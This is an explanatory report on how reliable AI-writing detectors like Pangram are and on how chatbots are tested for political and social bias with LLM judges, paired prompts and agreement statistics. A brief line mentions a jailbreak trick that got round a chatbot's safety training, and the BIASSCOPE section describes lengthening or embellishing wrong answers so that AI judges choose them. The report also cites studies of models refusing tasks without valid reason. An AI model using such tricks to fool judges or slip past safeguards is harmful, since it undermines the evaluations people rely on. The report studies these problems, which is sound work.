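In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled about 5% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% mixed, or 9.1% in total. The University of Maryland led the study, but Requarth (2026) notes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four of the authors were Pangram employees.

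To check for false positives, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. It flagged five, or 0.1%. With a false positive rate f of 0.1%, the true share in the main collection is 9% if Pangram catches everything and 10% if it catches 90%. Mistakes at this rate therefore hardly affect the estimated share, although about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false positives.

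The rate for opinion pieces in three national papers may not hold for local weather reports or articles in other languages. Pangram flagged 31% of the non-English articles but 8% of the English ones, and some of that gap could come from translation. Russell and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. The translations scored lower on average than the originals, so machine translation probably didn't inflate the non-English figure. Russell and colleagues didn't test human translation.

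They also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of the human labels but only 78.4% of the AI labels, perhaps because the two detectors treat mixed text differently. If those rates held across the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of it, close to Pangram's 9.1%, but the detectors would disagree about more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram flagged. An editor could reasonably use either total, but whether a particular article is flagged, and its reporter's reputation harmed, might depend on which detector the editor uses.

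A reporter's employer matters too. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with about 4.5% of their opinion pieces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one in seven of the flags on news articles would be wrong, but only one in 50 of those on opinion pieces. (Pangram reports a much lower rate for news, 0.001%, at which almost every flag would be right.)

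### Conflicting verdicts on the same text

The newspaper study carries a disclaimer that it does not "assert definitive authorship attributions for any article". But it also named some of the writers whose work Pangram had flagged, including three with op-eds in *The Wall Street Journal*. James Taranto of the *Journal* ran those op-eds through Pangram's website himself and looked them up in the researchers' database. Requarth quotes his results:

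| Writer | Label in the paper | Label in the database | Taranto's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | AI-generated | Mixed | 100% human |
| Spencer | AI-generated | AI-generated | 44% AI, 56% human |
| Saphier | AI-generated | Mixed | 100% AI |

Spencer told Taranto that he doesn't use AI at all, though he shows drafts to friends. Blum said he checks his grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output into his drafts. Saphier said she had sometimes pasted in AI-edited text but had since stopped.

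Software updates may explain some of the differences. The study used version 2.0 of Pangram, while its links to individual results show verdicts from version 3.2. Russell and colleagues say the two versions gave consistent labels, which is hard to reconcile with these three op-eds. Three disputed articles can't show how often verdicts change, so they don't justify Taranto's conclusion that the inconsistency discredits any accusation based on Pangram. But a writer whose column goes from "AI-generated" to "100% human" has good reason to object to the original label. In a count of 186,507 articles, changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

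Verdicts can also depend on how much of a text someone pastes in. After a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI, Pangram scored a 300-word passage as 100% AI and the whole 5,000-word essay as 100% human, both with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer says he used no AI. He could also cut the flagged passage into pieces that Pangram classified as human. In another test, he added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017, and Pangram classified the result as 100% AI.

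A founder of Pangram replied in the comments that version 3.3 classified text in segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and could label a whole segment AI because part of it was AI-written. He also said that a 100% result on a 5,000-word essay is much stronger evidence than the same result on one paragraph. Pangram's website displayed both results the same way, so a reader who wanted to accuse deBoer could choose which passage to test.

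### Many chances for a false flag

Even a detector that is almost never wrong about one text may eventually be wrong about a person who writes a lot. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, applied Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to a student who submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during four years of college. If the student wrote all n of them, the chance of at least one false flag is:

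1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This is 4.9% for 500 pieces and 9.5% for 1,000. Requarth reports that Narayanan therefore estimated that 5% to 10% of students would be falsely accused.

The number of pieces may be too high. Penn (2026), in *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations*, assumes 60 assignments a year, or 240 over four years, which would lower the chance to 2.4%. The choice of detector affects the chance more. According to Pangram, its competitor Turnitin advertises a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200. At that rate, a student with 240 honest assignments would have a 70% chance of at least one false flag.

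#### Why the errors probably cluster

The formula assumes that errors on different texts are independent, which is unlikely for essays by the same student because people carry their style from one essay to the next. deBoer argues that whatever features of a person's writing trigger Pangram will keep triggering it, and Penn also notes that the errors aren't independent.

Clustering changes who receives the false flags without changing the total. Suppose 10,000 students each submit 1,000 pieces of their own work. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector produces about 1,000 false flags. If the flags are independent, they fall on about 950 students, nearly all of whom get just one. Now suppose that 100 of the students write in a style that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the time, and that it never flags anyone else. Those 100 students get all 1,000 false flags, or about ten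 each.

If errors cluster, Narayanan's figure overstates how many students would be falsely accused, but those accused would find it much harder to clear their names. A disciplinary panel would probably see ten flags as overwhelming evidence. The chance of false flags on two particular essays would be 1 in 100 million if errors were independent, but for one of the 100 unlucky students it is 1 in 10,000.

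Measuring this clustering would take many essays from each of many students. Epoch AI's test can't measure it for Pangram or GPTZero, because neither falsely flagged any text in that test.

Accusers also create more chances for error when they test one text in many pieces. deBoer had published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release and assumed an average of 15 paragraphs in each. That makes 18,000 paragraphs, of which a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag about two. The number could well be higher, because detectors make more mistakes on short texts. Anyone who saw only a screenshot of one flagged paragraph wouldn't know how many others had passed.

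### *Shy Girl* and other disputed cases

Most of the recent high-profile accusations of AI writing began with Pangram, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. One of the most damaging concerned *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard self-published in February 2025. The publisher Hachette released a British edition that November and planned an American one for April 2026. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that readers had complained about the prose for months.

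A test by Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text of *Shy Girl*, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. He posted his findings on X in January. Alexandra Alter then investigated for *The New York Times*, which brought evidence of AI use to Hachette in March. The publisher cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. In Alter's report, which the blog reallyducksoup (2026) reposted, Spero described the book as AI-generated "or very heavily A.I. assisted".

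The *Times* also ran passages through several detectors and noted gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. This support is weaker than it may seem because trained detectors respond largely to the style of AI assistants, so the scores and the AI-like habits may reflect the same features of the prose.

Ballard denied using AI and said an editor was responsible for the suspect passages. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she told the *Times*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she planned legal action and therefore couldn't explain exactly how the book had been edited with AI. The two sides may agree that AI changed the text but disagree about who used it and how much. A detector can't show whether Ballard or her editor used a chatbot. Hachette requires original work and asks authors to disclose AI use, but whether Ballard was responsible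 for her editor's changes depends on her contract and what she knew.

In another case, an author's account of the writing process mattered more. In July 2026, Jerry Falade, a doctoral student, lost a book deal worth more than $2 million with the publisher Minotaur. His agents said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). One agent said Falade had given conflicting answers about his use of AI. KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reported that Falade called himself "definitely innocent". Conflicting answers are evidence beyond a detector's score, but they don't prove that AI wrote the book either.

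Some flags have turned out to be right. The economist Claudia Sahm ran a *Wall Street Journal* column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller through Pangram, which labelled all of it AI-written. According to Fast Company Middle East, Druckenmiller then said he had used AI. He told the news site NOTUS that he writes everything with AI, for the same reason he uses a calculator for mathematics.

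Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported that Pangram labelled ten of 310 guest columns from one month in the three national papers as AI and another 40 as partly AI. At the 0.1% false-positive rate from the newspaper study, fewer than one of these flags would be wrong, so AI was probably involved in nearly all of those 50 columns.

People can still dispute how much of a text AI wrote. Pangram labelled a *Washington Post* column by the provost of Dartmouth 100% AI. He said that the essay came from his own thinking, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the *Post* had then edited it several times. If his account is right, the flag was correct that he had used AI but greatly overstated its part in the essay. The *Journal* defended Druckenmiller's column on the grounds that the argument was his,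 while *The New York Times* prohibits using AI to draft guest essays.

### Whether to act on a flag

Narayanan's calculation can make flags sound less reliable than they are. Suppose again that 10,000 students each submit 1,000 pieces, but now AI wrote a tenth of each student's pieces and the detector catches 90% of those. The detector produces 900,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, so 99.9% of its flags are right. If the errors are independent, about 860 students still receive at least one false flag for work they wrote themselves. Which figure people stress will depend on whether they want to catch cheating or protect honest students.

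Requarth, who teaches at New York University, originally argued that detectors were suitable only for studying large bodies of text. On April 17, 2026, he added a correction at the top of his article, after arguing with Spero on social media, returning to the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists. He now accepted that he had been wrong about this limit and that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models, even short passages. He still thought that companies' error rates might not hold in real use and objected to Spero's public accusations against named journalists.

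A flag on a long essay from a class where many students use AI is still much stronger evidence than a flag on one paragraph that an opponent found by searching a writer's archive.­

#### What vendors and schools allow

Detector companies generally tell customers not to punish anyone based on a score alone. Turnitin says its results should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student" and calls for further scrutiny and human judgment, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Originality.ai's terms go further and forbid using its output about a person in any way that could affect them legally or materially. In its 2024 technical report, Pangram discourages using its detector as the sole arbiter of academic integrity. Requarth contrasts that advice with a post in which Spero accused a *Guardian* journalist of increasingly relying on AI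 and offered Pangram's results as "receipts".

Some universities have gone beyond restricting how staff use scores. New York University disabled Turnitin's AI detection. The University of Texas at Austin prohibited the use of any third-party detector to evaluate student work and warned that staff who bought one themselves might be personally liable for damages.

School practice varies more. The district that includes Eleanor Roosevelt High School in Maryland advises teachers not to rely on detectors. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* reports that a teacher there nevertheless lowered 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz's grade after a detector gave her assignment a 30.76% probability of AI use. Ostovitz said the work was hers and asked the teacher to try another detector, but got no reply. The teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI after meeting her mother. Ostovitz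 now runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which takes about half an hour per assignment.

John Grady, a teacher near Cleveland, uses GPTZero to decide which essays to examine further. If an essay scores above 50%, he checks its revision history for time spent and number of edits. If those look suspicious too, he asks the student to explain. He says about three-quarters of the students who used AI admit it, and they have to rewrite the essay for less credit. A revision history can support an honest student's account in a way that another detector's score can't.

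Penn argues that the only acceptable rate of false accusation is zero whenever the result matters. Hardly any evidence of misconduct meets that standard, and a teacher's own suspicions don't either. But Penn's objection is stronger when a school treats a flag as proof than when it uses one to start a conversation.

Acting on flags may also make later flags less reliable. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle describes testing students' reading responses from seven years of a university course. Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses from before ChatGPT, although by the rule of three its false-positive rate on such work could still be as high as 1.1%. In fall 2025, it flagged 21 of the 50 responses sampled. The next term, Reagle told students that Pangram would check every response, required version histories, and gave AI-written work a zero. Pangram then flagged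 three of 50 responses.

Reagle doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. If they stopped, each remaining flag is weaker evidence of AI use, because more of the work being checked is honest. The policy also coincided with a record number of students dropping the course in the first week and Reagle's lowest teaching evaluations of the period. Reagle plans to stop requiring well-written responses in fall 2027 and rely more on in-class quizzes.

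## How AI tools look for bias and how far their scores can be trusted

Tools that check for bias define it in very different ways. Some look for slanted wording. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that calls the same military action a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when another does. Other tools look for stereotypes, such as the clinic newsletter's remark that older patients are "naturally slow".

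Bias can also mean unequal treatment of matched cases. For example, a chatbot might give a 35-year-old patient full instructions for the clinic's booking app but tell a 75-year-old with the same question to ask a relative. Both replies may be polite and free of stereotypes. The bias shows only when they are compared, so a tool that reads one text at a time can't find it.

### Scoring one text at a time

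The simplest tool is a program that searches text for words on a list. A list of slurs would miss the clinic's sentence, because "naturally" and "slow" are ordinary words. Adding the phrase "naturally slow" would catch it, but the program would also flag a patient's letter complaining about the phrase.

Lists of phrases work better for narrowing down a search. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages. To find the passages in which a model had refused the task, they searched for typical refusal phrases in each language, then checked every match by hand and confirmed 790 refusals. The hand check removed false alarms but couldn't recover refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

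A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Amayuelas and colleagues built one to score the political slant of news articles and other passages. For each combination of model, language and topic, it works like this:

1. The model writes ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten on the topic in general. One prompt asked for a news article about climate change that focused on mitigation and supported environmental policies.
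2. A second program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A simple classifier learns to separate the ten passages in favour from the ten against.
4. The classifier scores the ten general passages on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case in favour).

A score of zero therefore means that the classifier can't place a passage on either side as that model argued them in that language. It doesn't mean the passage is in the political centre of any country.

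The scores are much more reliable when averaged than for single articles. For individual passages, the rank correlation between the classifier's scores and each person's ratings was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between people. After averaging by topic, the classifier's correlation with each person rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. Authorship detectors are also more reliable on a body of text than on a single piece of it.

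The third option is a language-model judge with a written rubric. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the judge a user's request, a chatbot's answer and two sample answers, one left-wing and one right-wing. The judge rates the chatbot's answer from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), with 3 as balanced. It also scores helpfulness from 0 to 2, because a chatbot could otherwise get a 3 by saying nothing of substance.

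The left-wing and right-wing sample answers set the ends of the scale, so whoever writes them largely decides what counts as balanced. If the left-wing sample is mild and the right-wing sample is extreme, a moderately left-wing answer will seem closer to the left end than it should.

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a test in which three models scored each answer on a five-point scale without being told which model had written it, and the median became the final score. If the scores were 2, 3 and 5, the result would be 3. Taking the median removes the effect of one outlying score, but not of a bias that two of the three judges share.

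### Testing in pairs

To detect unequal treatment, testers write two prompts that differ only in the group or political side they mention, score both outputs, and subtract one score from the other. They repeat this for many pairs and average the differences.

Suppose the clinic tests its chatbot with 400 questions, each in two versions, one from a patient aged 35 and the other from a patient aged 75. A judge scores how helpful each reply is, from 0 to 1. The replies to the younger patient score 0.03 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be off by chance, is:

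standard error = 0.3 / √400 = 0.015

The average gap is twice its standard error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.06, which is weak evidence of a gap. Individual pairs are almost no evidence. If the differences follow a bell curve, the older patient got the better reply in about 46% of pairs, so a newspaper could easily find dozens of striking examples in either direction.

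The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the clinic produced its 400 pairs by filling in 40 templates ten times each, and each template gave the same gap all ten times, it would effectively have only 40 observations. The standard error would be 0.047, and the 0.03 gap could easily be due to chance. Abboud and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole templates when they calculate their confidence intervals.

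An average near zero can also hide biases that cancel out. A chatbot that favours younger patients on technical questions and older patients on medical ones might have no gap overall. One solution is to report the gap for each kind of question. Another is to measure how much the two replies differ, regardless of whom the difference favours.

Abboud and colleagues measured the size of the differences in a test of seven models on international conflicts. Their prompts describe a fictional attack by one country on another and then swap the countries. The year, the invented place names and all the other facts stay the same. The model must classify the attack under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the sides. A judge then compares the two answers on five points, including the wording and the legal standards applied, and scores each point from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3, for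 a maximum total of 15.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so a total of 3 means little without a baseline. For a baseline, Abboud and colleagues used pairs of invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and pairs of real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers also reworded the opening sentence of a prompt without swapping any countries. The rewording alone changed the answers substantially, but swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

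### The writer's gap and the judge's gap

So far, the clinic has assumed that its judge scores replies to both patients by the same standard. The judge is itself a language model, though, and it may mark replies to older patients more harshly or more generously. The average difference in its scores is really a sum:

measured gap = writer's gap + judge's gap

For example, replies to the younger patient might deserve 0.75 on average and replies to the older one 0.74, a true gap of 0.01. If the judge scores replies to older patients 0.02 too low, the measured gap is 0.03. But the measured gap would also be 0.03 if the true gap were 0.05 and the judge scored the older patient's replies 0.02 too high. Testing more pairs doesn't help the clinic tell these cases apart. With 40,000 pairs, the standard error would fall to 0.0015, but the measured gap would still include the judge's bias.

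The clinic can estimate the judge's gap by having it score identical replies. It submits each of 400 replies twice, in separate sessions, changing only the patient's stated age. Since the text is the same, any difference in scores comes from the judge. Suppose the average gap is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.005. Subtracting it from the gap measured earlier leaves 0.01 for the chatbot. The standard errors of the two measurements combine to √(0.015² + 0.005²), or about 0.016, so the chatbot's gap could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.04, and the earlier weak evidence against it is gone.

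This correction works only if identical replies deserve the same score whatever the patient's age. That is true of directions for using an app, but advice on a drug dose may be right for a 35-year-old and wrong for a 75-year-old. The gap in the judge's scores may also depend on the text. For example, a judge might ignore the patient's age when a reply is excellent but not when it is mediocre. In that case, the clinic should run the check on replies of the same quality as those in the main test.

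Hiding the label from the judge is another way to reduce its gap. Abboud and colleagues had their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and a second judge from another company rescore some of the answers with the country names removed, and the scores changed little. Two people also scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores and agreed reasonably well with the main judge.

The study needed these checks even though it had control pairs. A judge with a slant about Russia and Ukraine presumably has none about Estrygon and Barataria, so its slant would have widened the difference between the real conflicts and the controls.

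Bias is harder to test for with political essays. Changing one label can't turn an essay for gun control into an essay against it, so testers can't submit the same text once for each side. They could instead give the judge pairs of opposing essays that supporters of both sides had rated equally good, but they would first have to find essays whose quality both sides agree on.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations

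Two of the leading AI developers published automated tests of political bias in late 2025. Both used their own models as judges.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. There are 100 topics, each with five questions: a neutral one, a mild and an emotionally charged one from the liberal side, and a mild and a charged one from the conservative side. GPT-5 thinking, the judge, looks for five faults in each answer:

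- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

It then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

The older models' worst bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mild questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions moved the answers further from neutrality than charged conservative ones.

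That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions differ in much more than their political side. On immigration, the charged liberal question mentions racism and dying children, while the charged conservative one mentions an invasion and asks about using the military. The stronger pull may therefore come from how OpenAI wrote the questions.

The scale has no natural zero in practice either, because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0. The company used those answers to check the AI judge while developing it, but its account of the evaluation includes no figure for how often the judge agreed with people.

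OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges this is partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If, say, one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story. The two prompts in each pair take opposing political sides, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assesses whether the responses are similarly thorough, engaged and well supported. A pair would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The judge separately records whether a response acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

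In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. The setup may have favoured Claude, because it ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any standing instructions. Anthropic used other companies' instructions where they were public, but says such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

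Anthropic tested other judges with the same rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. The models were therefore more consistent than people, but that doesn't make them accurate, and Anthropic published no figure for how often its judge agreed with people.

The judges' disagreements followed a pattern. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two companies' judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Claude marked these pairs as failing. Both judges had the same instructions but apparently weighted parts of them differently.

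*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used the same 1,350 pairs to test a new training method, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and training examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper presents its results as only indicative, because a judge may favour text that resembles a related model's output.

#### The same method in 16 languages

The largest independent use of Anthropic's method is in a study by Amayuelas and colleagues. They used a Google model to judge whether 12,318 pairs of passages, written for and against a position, helped both sides equally. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics, with only 60% to 75% of pairs rated even-handed, and the imbalance went in the same direction in all 11 models.

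The overall rate depends heavily on the judge. Three judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of pairs even-handed, so the strictest found about five times as many uneven pairs as the most lenient. All three found the same worst topics and the same direction of bias, which makes those findings more credible than any single percentage. The agreement could still come from the judges rather than the writers, because judges trained on similar text may share a weakness.

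The study is also a reason to be careful with results from American English, the focus of both developers' tests. The prompting language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation in the classifier's slant scores as the choice of model did. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so no single correction works for, say, Spanish. Systematic variation made up only 12% of the total. The other 88% was among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently.

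### One test, several answers

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* reported far more bias in ChatGPT than OpenAI had. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to several models and labelled each answer by hand as including left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

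A blog post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, describes an attempt to reproduce the newspaper's results. The results were similar with the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The blogger then removed the restrictions in stages. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
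|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post*'s result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The blogger kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Questions that didn't meet this standard, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, counted as "fringe".

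GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the blogger's two judges, matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels, and a different model had matched 98% of the reporter's labels in Schaul's own check. The dispute was over how to interpret the labels. People could agree that a 30-word answer contained only left-leaning arguments and still disagree about whether that showed political bias or a lack of space.

The figure rose again under a different rubric, which had the judges look for any preference for one side, including in answers that discussed both. They found a leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, though only 10.5% of its answers were solidly left-wing overall. A journalist could therefore report that GPT-5.5 is biased 11%, 16%, 73% or 80% of the time, and cite a reasonably careful test for each number.

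These findings are consistent with GPT-5's 89% in Anthropic's test, even ignoring the difference in model versions. Anthropic asked models to help each side in turn, while Schaul asked open questions and checked which side the answers took. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still recommend the tax whenever someone asks for its view. A company needs a test like Anthropic's to check whether a writing assistant is fair, and one like Schaul's to check whether a chatbot is a neutral source of information.

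### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement rates such as 92% or 98% look impressive, but two judges can agree often without detecting the same thing. If each flags a random 5% of texts, they will both pass 90.25% of them and both flag 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Where p is the share of texts on which the judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance:

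κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025), in *CoBia*, compared automatic judges on chatbot answers about social groups. They gave one model, Llama 3.3 70B, two sets of instructions. As the Bias Judge, it checked whether an answer agreed with a biased opinion, directly or by implication. As the NLI Judge (for natural language inference), it checked whether the answer logically supported the opinion, negated it or stayed neutral.

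The two judges agreed on 79% of answers, but their kappa was only 0.53. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 55%, the rate expected if each judge flagged about a third of the answers at random. The judges therefore beat chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 45. Both judges used the same model, so their disagreements presumably came from their instructions.

People agreed with each other about as well. Two people who followed the Bias Judge's instructions had a kappa of 0.54, and two who followed the NLI Judge's had 0.55. (These figures use Fleiss' kappa, a closely related measure.) A third automatic judge, IBM's trained classifier Granite Guardian, agreed with the other two judges on 67% and 70% of answers, but its average kappa with the people was only 0.10. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that it was trained on shorter texts and couldn't handle long answers that, for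 example, acknowledged a bias and then rejected it.

Some disagreements clearly came from answers containing foul language that wasn't directed at the group in question. A well-known trick for getting round a chatbot's safety training often produced such answers. The Bias Judge and Granite Guardian tended to flag them, much as a word list would. The NLI Judge often didn't, and when it disagreed with the Bias Judge on these answers, it matched the majority of the four people 83% of the time.

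Anthropic's agreement figures also look less impressive when converted to kappa. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two judges who each passed 90% of pairs would agree on 82% by chance, so 92% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.56. That is respectable, but Nikeghbal and colleagues' judges had a similar kappa and disagreed on a fifth of all answers. On the same assumption, the 85% agreement among people would be a kappa of only 0.17, though the people did a slightly different exercise and may have passed a different share.

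### Length and order

A judge's score can also change for reasons unrelated to bias in the text. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, then had another model rewrite the worse answer to make it longer. For a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of the worse answer roughly doubled, and the judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%. The error rate of a Mistral model rose from 34.7% to 65.7%, so both judges became less accurate than random guessing.

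Cutting the padded answers back to their original length removed the effect. The Mistral judge then made fewer mistakes than at the start, perhaps because answers that stop in the middle are easy to reject.

These models are small, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But Lai and colleagues also built a set of 1,178 difficult pairs in which the wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than before but were superficially appealing in other ways. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of the five models tested, 20.4% of the time. The researchers kept only pairs that another model had got wrong, so these rates exaggerate how often judges fail on ordinary text.

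Length is hard to handle in a test of even-handedness because it is sometimes relevant. If a chatbot writes 600 words for one party and 200 for the other, the difference may be the unequal treatment the tester wants to find. But the judge should ignore the difference if both essays make the same four points and one is just wordier. Reporting the average length for each side next to the judge's scores would at least show readers when length might matter.

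The effect of answer order is easier to deal with. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed AI judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. A consistent judge would choose the same answer each time. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. In difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers and they were of similar quality, even the best models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent nearly a quarter of the time. People were inconsistent on about a third of difficult pairs.

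Suppose an AI judge adds 0.1 to the score of whichever answer comes first. If the true gap between two answers is 0.03, the measured gap will be 0.13 in one order and −0.07 in the other. The average is 0.03, so running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect. Abboud and colleagues ran comparisons in both orders throughout their study. In Feng and colleagues' tests, having the judge write its own rubric before comparing the answers reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. Neither method removes a preference for long answers, whose length doesn't change with the order.

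### Whose labels should count

Testers usually check an AI judge against labels from people. When those people disagree, testers commonly use the majority vote, which can favour the views of people the text doesn't affect.

Suppose 100 people read the sentence about older patients being "naturally slow". Of the 20 readers over 65, 16 call it biased. Of the 80 younger readers, 24 do. That makes 40 out of 100, so the majority label is "not biased", even though 80% of the readers the sentence describes disagree. A judge that flags the sentence would be marked wrong. Reporting the two groups' rates separately takes no extra effort and lets the clinic decide whose reaction matters for a newsletter that goes mainly to older patients.

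One way to check for political slant is to ask the public. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models to match. Schaul reports that 10,000 Americans took part and that they preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party's views.

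That approach makes sense if the goal is a chatbot that people on both sides trust. It works less well for questions with a factual answer. If many people perceive an accurate statement about vaccines as slanted, their labels indicate how they will receive it, not whether the chatbot should change it.

Public opinion also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 political issues with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. Because the middle of American politics is different, a chatbot could pass this test and fail one based on the views of Democrats and Republicans.

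Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that the middle is itself a political position. Presenting both sides is also a choice. In Schaul's test, Gemini gave arguments for and against using the American military to conquer territory for resources, while no other model argued for it. A judge whose rubric rewards covering both sides would score Gemini highest on that question, but many readers would not.

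## Finding contradictions within documents and collections

A contradiction is easy to confirm but can take a lot of work to find. An employer may have hundreds of rules, written over many years by people who never read each other's. Software can now find many of the conflicts among them, but most of the evidence comes from contradictions that testers planted, and the results look weaker on ones that arose naturally.

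### When two rules conflict

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test based on scope, in which two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. Asking whether both clauses can be true doesn't quite make sense, because rules are neither true nor false.

Suppose one of the clinic's rules requires staff to request leave at least 14 days ahead, and another bars receptionists from requesting it more than 7 days ahead. A receptionist can't obey both, so the rules conflict, even though nurses can follow the first without trouble. The rules wouldn't conflict if the second covered only volunteers, who aren't staff, because nobody would fall under both. They also wouldn't conflict if the second required receptionists to give at least 30 days' notice. The numbers would still differ, but a receptionist could satisfy both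 rules by giving 30 days.

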